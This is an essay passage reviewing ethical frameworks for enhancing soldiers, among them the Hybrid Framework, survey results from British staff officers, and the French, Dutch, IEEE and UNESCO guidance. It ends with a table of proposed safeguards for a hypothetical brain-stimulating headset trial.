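Lawsuits and medical records help a soldier only after an injury. Since 2013, academics, defence ministries and international bodies have proposed standards for deciding beforehand whether and on what terms to enhance soldiers. Most cover enhancement in general, so they apply to devices an army has already issued as well as to trials like the headset study. They give commanders long lists of things to consider, but few name anyone who could stop a project that fails to meet the standard.

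### The Hybrid Framework

The most influential proposal is the Hybrid Framework, a set of nine rules from *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013). Lin and colleagues argued that no existing branch of bioethics quite fits the military. Medical ethics puts the patient first, which an army at war can't always do. Public health ethics lets officials override individuals, but it deals with threats such as epidemics. The framework combines parts of both with risk assessment.

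1. The enhancement must serve a legitimate military purpose. An army may not enhance people for an illegal mission, or to help them excel at something while on leave.
2. It must be reasonably necessary, meaning that no other way of reaching the goal offers a better ratio of risks to benefits. Moreno and colleagues later applied much the same test.
3. Its benefits, including those to the unit and the country, must outweigh the risks to troops and civilians.
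4. It must preserve the soldier's dignity, which rules out severe disfigurement, for example.
5. It must burden the soldier as little as possible, and any distressing effects should be temporary or reversible.
6. The soldier should consent, but only in some circumstances.
7. The military should tell the public about its enhancement research, as far as security allows.
8. Commanders should spread risks and benefits widely, and draw lots if they have no good reason to choose one person over another.
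9. The military must hold superiors accountable for unreasonable decisions, such as bullying subordinates into taking an enhancement.

The third rule compares the risk of using an enhancement with the risk of going without it. For example, Lin and colleagues would permit an enhancement with a 20% chance of seriously harming a soldier's health if it made the mission so much more efficient that the soldier's chance of a comparable injury fell by 30%. This reasoning works for a proven device, but in the headset trial nobody knows yet how much the headset would reduce the chance of injury.

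The consent rule is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues doubt that service members can ever agree without pressure, and they cite a Navy consent form for Dexedrine with the same catch as the Air Force's. They argue strongly for consent only in studies of exceptionally risky enhancements, especially if only some members of a unit take part. That might exclude a headset with mild side effects. The Common Rule would still require consent for the headset trial, so the framework adds little there. It is more useful for issued equipment, where soldiers don't have the rights of research subjects.

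Michael Gross, who writes on military medical ethics, argues that experiments require consent because they put the risk on a few people. Lin and colleagues reply that researchers could give a device to a whole unit and compare the results with earlier records, so everyone would share the risk. Unequal risk therefore can't be the only reason for consent. If all 120 soldiers wore a working headset, each would still be taking a risk without knowing whether the device helps.

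Because Lin and colleagues expect little from consent, they rely on oversight. They want military doctors to urge caution, and they suggest an independent group of security-cleared experts in law and bioethics, modelled on the committee that advised the National Institutes of Health on genetic engineering research. The group would review and approve formal enhancement experiments, programmes such as DARPA's and, if military necessity permits, the use of enhancements in the field. This is the framework's most practical idea, though they present it only as an option.

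### What staff officers thought of the rules

*Neuroenhancements in the Military* reports on three workshops that presented the nine rules to staff officers at Britain's staff college in Shrivenham. The workshops had 8, 24 and 10 participants. The officers, lieutenant colonels or the equivalent, attended in their free time. The first group had an open discussion. The other two discussed invented cases, including a pilot offered a stimulant, a wounded soldier with an unusually strong artificial limb, and implants that let others monitor and enhance a soldier's abilities from a distance.

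The officers strongly endorsed three rules: necessity, benefits that outweigh risks, and dignity. They regarded remote manipulation of a soldier's mind as a serious breach of dignity. They gave moderate support to consent and stressed the right to refuse. The researchers concluded that the officers indirectly endorsed transparency, fair distribution and the accountability of superiors. The conclusion about accountability seems generous, because nobody in the workshops discussed superiors who bully subordinates into accepting an enhancement.

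The researchers thought two rules needed revision. One was legitimate military purpose, because a soldier still has an implant while on leave. The other was the rule on minimising burdens, because it assumes that reversibility benefits the soldier. The officers thought it unfair to replace a veteran's advanced artificial limb with an ordinary one. The researchers cite an American study in which people had to return prototype artificial hands, and some described this as worse than losing their own hand. Neither problem affects the headset much, since soldiers can take it off.

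The researchers then invited 1,353 officers from later courses to take an online survey and analysed 332 responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents served in European forces. They rated 16 statements about enhancement pills, brain implants and artificial limbs linked to the nervous system.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Personnel should decide freely whether to join research on enhancement pills | 91.0% |
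| Personnel should decide freely whether to join research on neural implants | 88.8% |
| Personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take enhancement pills | 74.1% |
| The military should supply enhancement pills to support mission goals | 30.7% |
| Before surgery, personnel should learn whether they can keep a military implant after leaving | 96.1% |
| An enhancing implant that the military supplied is military property | 23.9% |

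More officers supported a right to refuse research than a right to refuse an order. A commander's reaction to a refusal could therefore depend on whether an exercise counts as a trial or as operational use. Officers who had deployed more often were less willing to let personnel refuse pills or decide freely about research on implants. The survey is good evidence that staff officers accept voluntary research in principle, but it doesn't show how they would treat a subordinate who declined a study they wanted to succeed.

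### The French opinion

According to *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, the official frameworks published so far, including Canada's of 2017, draw heavily on the Hybrid Framework. The *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020), by the ethics committee that advises France's armed forces ministry, is stricter in several ways. It sets out 13 principles and 17 guidelines for the next ten years. The committee wants the military to study each enhancement's health effects, compare it with alternatives, seek reversibility and follow up the people who receive it.

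Six of the guidelines are prohibitions. Among other things, they forbid cognitive enhancements that affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire, and any enhancement that could jeopardise a return to civilian life. They also forbid using an enhancement before anyone has researched its effects, even with the soldier's consent. The committee allows no exception to this in extreme situations and rejects any appeal to soldiers' duty of ultimate sacrifice.

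Another of the committee's principles is that enhancements must not become a reason to cut the forces' resources or, except in exceptional circumstances, to lengthen duty periods. A French commander who followed this advice could not use the headset to halve the number of guards. American review boards are not supposed to consider consequences of this kind.

The committee is less strict on consent. It treats consent as the norm but allows justified exceptions, which the military must define formally. The military must always tell soldiers the risks and record that it has done so, even when the high command orders an enhancement without their consent. France already makes some vaccines and malaria treatment compulsory, but the committee wants soldiers to have a choice about substances that affect alertness, because many don't need them. It notes that 37% of French air force pilots in the 2011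 Harmattan operation did not take slow-release caffeine, although they flew at night. This is a counterexample to the claim that tired aircrews can't be allowed to decline stimulants.

The committee recognises that soldiers may face "implicit coercion" from their teams. But it recommends that soldiers who do the same job in a unit generally receive the same enhancement, unless they are medically unfit for it. Anyone who refused would therefore stand out.

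The Defence Ethics Committee's opinion covers only enhancements that cross the "body barrier", such as drugs and implants. The committee left out neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a reading of it, because it is non-invasive and the soldier takes part knowingly. The same reasoning would probably exclude a headset that only records. The closed-loop headset is harder to classify because it stays outside the body but sends current into it. The committee has since published opinions on soldiers' digital environment (2022) and on military AI (*Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, 2025).

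The opinion is advisory. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that invasive enhancements were not part of current plans, but that the opinion "isn't set in stone" (CNN, 2020). The committee's independence is also open to question. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, its original members included a serving director in the ministry and a general who became head of the military health service in October 2020. The Académie de marine, a French learned society, published a critique questioning whether a committee dedicated to defence should settle a matter that concerns the whole of society. The opinion leaves the review of research to the ministry's own research ethics committee.

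### Dutch questions and international statements

*A Framework to Integrate Ethical, Legal, and Societal Aspects (ELSA)* (Steen, Hogenelst and Huijgen, 2025) offers a method for discussing an enhancement but does not set limits. Researchers at the Dutch applied science organisation TNO developed it through interviews and workshops with Dutch military personnel. Participants start from a realistic scenario and work through twelve aspects. The legal aspects are legality, necessity, autonomy and accountability; the ethical ones are dignity, fairness, agency and responsibility; and the societal ones are impact, democratic control, alignment with society's values, and public support. The group can change the device or the procedures around it during the discussion.

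Their worked example resembles the headset study. Victoria, a special forces soldier, wears a small vagus nerve stimulator behind her ear and can use it when she is exhausted. The device limits how often she can use it, but her commander monitors her use and can raise or lower the limit. Steen and colleagues conclude that this has little effect on her autonomy, because she decides when to use it. They also acknowledge that the stimulator could become part of the job, which would in effect force soldiers to use it.

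In this example, the answers depend heavily on what the participants assume. Steen and colleagues stipulate that the stimulator has no side effects. They say that no alternative with less impact works as well, but elsewhere they liken its effects to those of coffee. They also suggest that consent in the military may sometimes be implicit, which would be unacceptable in a trial. The method is good for finding problems early if some participant has a reason to challenge convenient assumptions, but it gives nobody the power to refuse.

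Casey and colleagues, who include one of the Dutch researchers, restated the framework as twelve questions for defence organisations. They found that earlier work had made too little progress in turning principles into practical guidance. They recommended using existing military decision procedures, with continuing review after deployment. That would make the questions easier to adopt, but the institution that wants the device would be the one answering them.

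The engineering association IEEE goes less far, because its preamble on military use contains no rules that a researcher could breach. In it, IEEE Brain warns that power dynamics in the chain of command could cause ethical problems, and lists safety, reversibility and digital security as further concerns. IEEE Brain urges people to address these before neurotechnology becomes common in the armed forces.

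UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The non-binding guidance advises states to set up legal and ethical frameworks to monitor the technology, according to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that the recommendation covers the technology from design to disposal and addresses research organisations and companies as well as states.

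The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists coercion and use in military or security settings among the risks of misuse. UNESCO's *Ethics of neurotechnology* warns against using neurotechnology to monitor and profile employees, and calls for explicit consent. A government could reasonably apply this guidance to a commander who receives soldiers' fatigue scores, since the armed forces employ them, but a soldier could not enforce it in court.

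### Safeguards against specific failures

The frameworks would help the 120 soldiers more if armed forces turned them into specific duties. The table lists safeguards and the problem each would address. Some come from these proposals, and others are suggested by the failures described earlier. "Partly" means a version exists somewhere but leaves a significant gap.

| Failure | Safeguard | Does it exist? | Who could enforce it? | Cost to the military | Best objection |
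|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to join | Civilian recruiters from outside the service | Partly. US rules keep a soldier's superiors away, but other officers may recruit | Review board | Staff time and access to bases | Outsiders may not know how a study affects a soldier's duties |
| Pressure to join | Confidential refusal | Proposal | Review board, with an outside body holding the names | More volunteers than the study needs | The unit will see who goes to the laboratory |
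| Relabelling as operational use | An independent decision, before use, on whether the exercise is research | Partly. The US Air Force requires a check before test events | The defence department's research protection office | A short delay for each device | Urgent equipment could arrive late |
| Drift of adaptive software | Fixed limits on stimulation, with new approval and consent to raise them | Partly. The FDA can approve plans for changing medical devices | Review board in a trial, FDA for medical devices | Slower improvement | Nobody may know the right limit |
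| Drift of adaptive software | An independent monitor who can stop the study | Partly. US review boards may require one | Review board | A qualified person on site | The job can become a formality |
| Misuse of neural data | A ban on using study recordings in personnel decisions | Proposal for the armed forces | Congress and the courts | Less information about fitness for duty | Hiding an illness could endanger others |
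| Captive reviewers | An external board with security-cleared members | Proposal. Some military boards have outside members | Congress | Clearances and some delay | The government controls the clearances |
| Captive reviewers | A public registry of trials, refusals and suspensions | Partly. Public registers list many trials, but not refusals by boards | Congress, with audits by GAO | Some loss of secrecy | Adversaries could learn what the military is developing |
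| Abandoned injuries | Guaranteed care after service, without proof of cause | Partly. Serving members receive care, but veterans must link an illness to the trial | Congress and the Department of Veterans Affairs | Decades of treatment for some people | The state would pay for some unrelated illnesses |

Most of these safeguards apply only if officials classify an exercise as research, so the first safeguard should be a check that they haven't labelled research as something else. Lin and colleagues describe one possible test, which Catherine and George Annas proposed after the Gulf War. It counts any use of an experimental product as an experiment, whatever the commander's purpose. This would stop an army from issuing an unapproved brain stimulator as equipment, but it wouldn't cover a wellness headband that the FDA has chosen not to regulate.

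A better rule would be based on what the device does. Any device that alters brain activity, or records it for later analysis, would need a decision from an official outside the command. The French ban on using unresearched enhancements would complement this by preventing commanders from skipping the trial and issuing an enhancement anyway. In an emergency, the official could decide within a day.

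Civilian recruiters would cost little and give soldiers one less reason to think that a superior wants them to agree. Confidential refusal is harder to achieve, and many officers might resist it. Officers at Shrivenham thought that soldiers on a mission should know who has been enhanced and how, because they need to predict what the others will do. That is a good reason for openness in combat, but no mission depends on knowing who declined a laboratory trial. If the Army moved the headset trial to a field exercise, the researchers could tell the unit who was wearing a headset without revealing who had refused.

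Limits on stimulation protect soldiers only if the person who wants better performance can't raise them. In the Dutch scenario the commander can, which is wrong for a trial and doubtful for issued equipment. Limits also can't protect someone who reacts badly to a permitted dose. An independent monitor could, and the defence department required one for riskier studies until 2020. The review board should choose the monitor, who should report to the board instead of the researchers so that the job doesn't become a formality. Paying a qualified person for ten nights would cost little compared with building the headset.

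There is a serious objection to restricting neural data, because keeping a recording secret could kill a helicopter crew if it suggests that the pilot has epilepsy. But researchers can refer the pilot to a doctor without giving the recording to the command. The doctor can then suspend the pilot from flying while ordinary medical tests establish whether there is an illness. Where there is no such danger, the ban should apply fully, including to using attention scores to choose whom to promote. Ongoing consent would add some protection, but a soldier under pressure could agree to too much.

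An external board would be the largest change. It should be able to refuse a study, and sponsors should not be able to take a refused study elsewhere. Because the government grants security clearances, an agency could remove a troublesome member by withdrawing theirs. Fixed terms and a right of appeal to Congress's defence committees would reduce this danger. A separate board for classified or high-risk enhancement studies would be enough at first. Lin and colleagues also want the board to consider deployments, which would help with relabelling, but commanders would resist this more strongly than review of research.

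A registry would let outsiders check whether the board ever rejects a study. The military could publish details of unclassified trials when they begin and only yearly totals for classified ones, since an adversary would learn little from the number of studies a board refused. Britain, France and other countries could publish the same totals, which would allow the first real comparison of how strict military boards are.

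Guaranteed care is the easiest safeguard to justify, because the people who benefit from the research would pay for its harms. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO official, told UN News that neurotechnology needs the same redress as other sectors. She compared it to a restaurant, where a diner who falls ill can complain without knowing how to cook. For the headset trial, the government could agree to presume that the study caused any seizure disorder that appears within, say, ten years, and pay for the treatment. Some of the 120 soldiers might develop one anyway, and the state would pay for their treatment by mistake, but that would be less unjust than making a sick veteran prove the cause.
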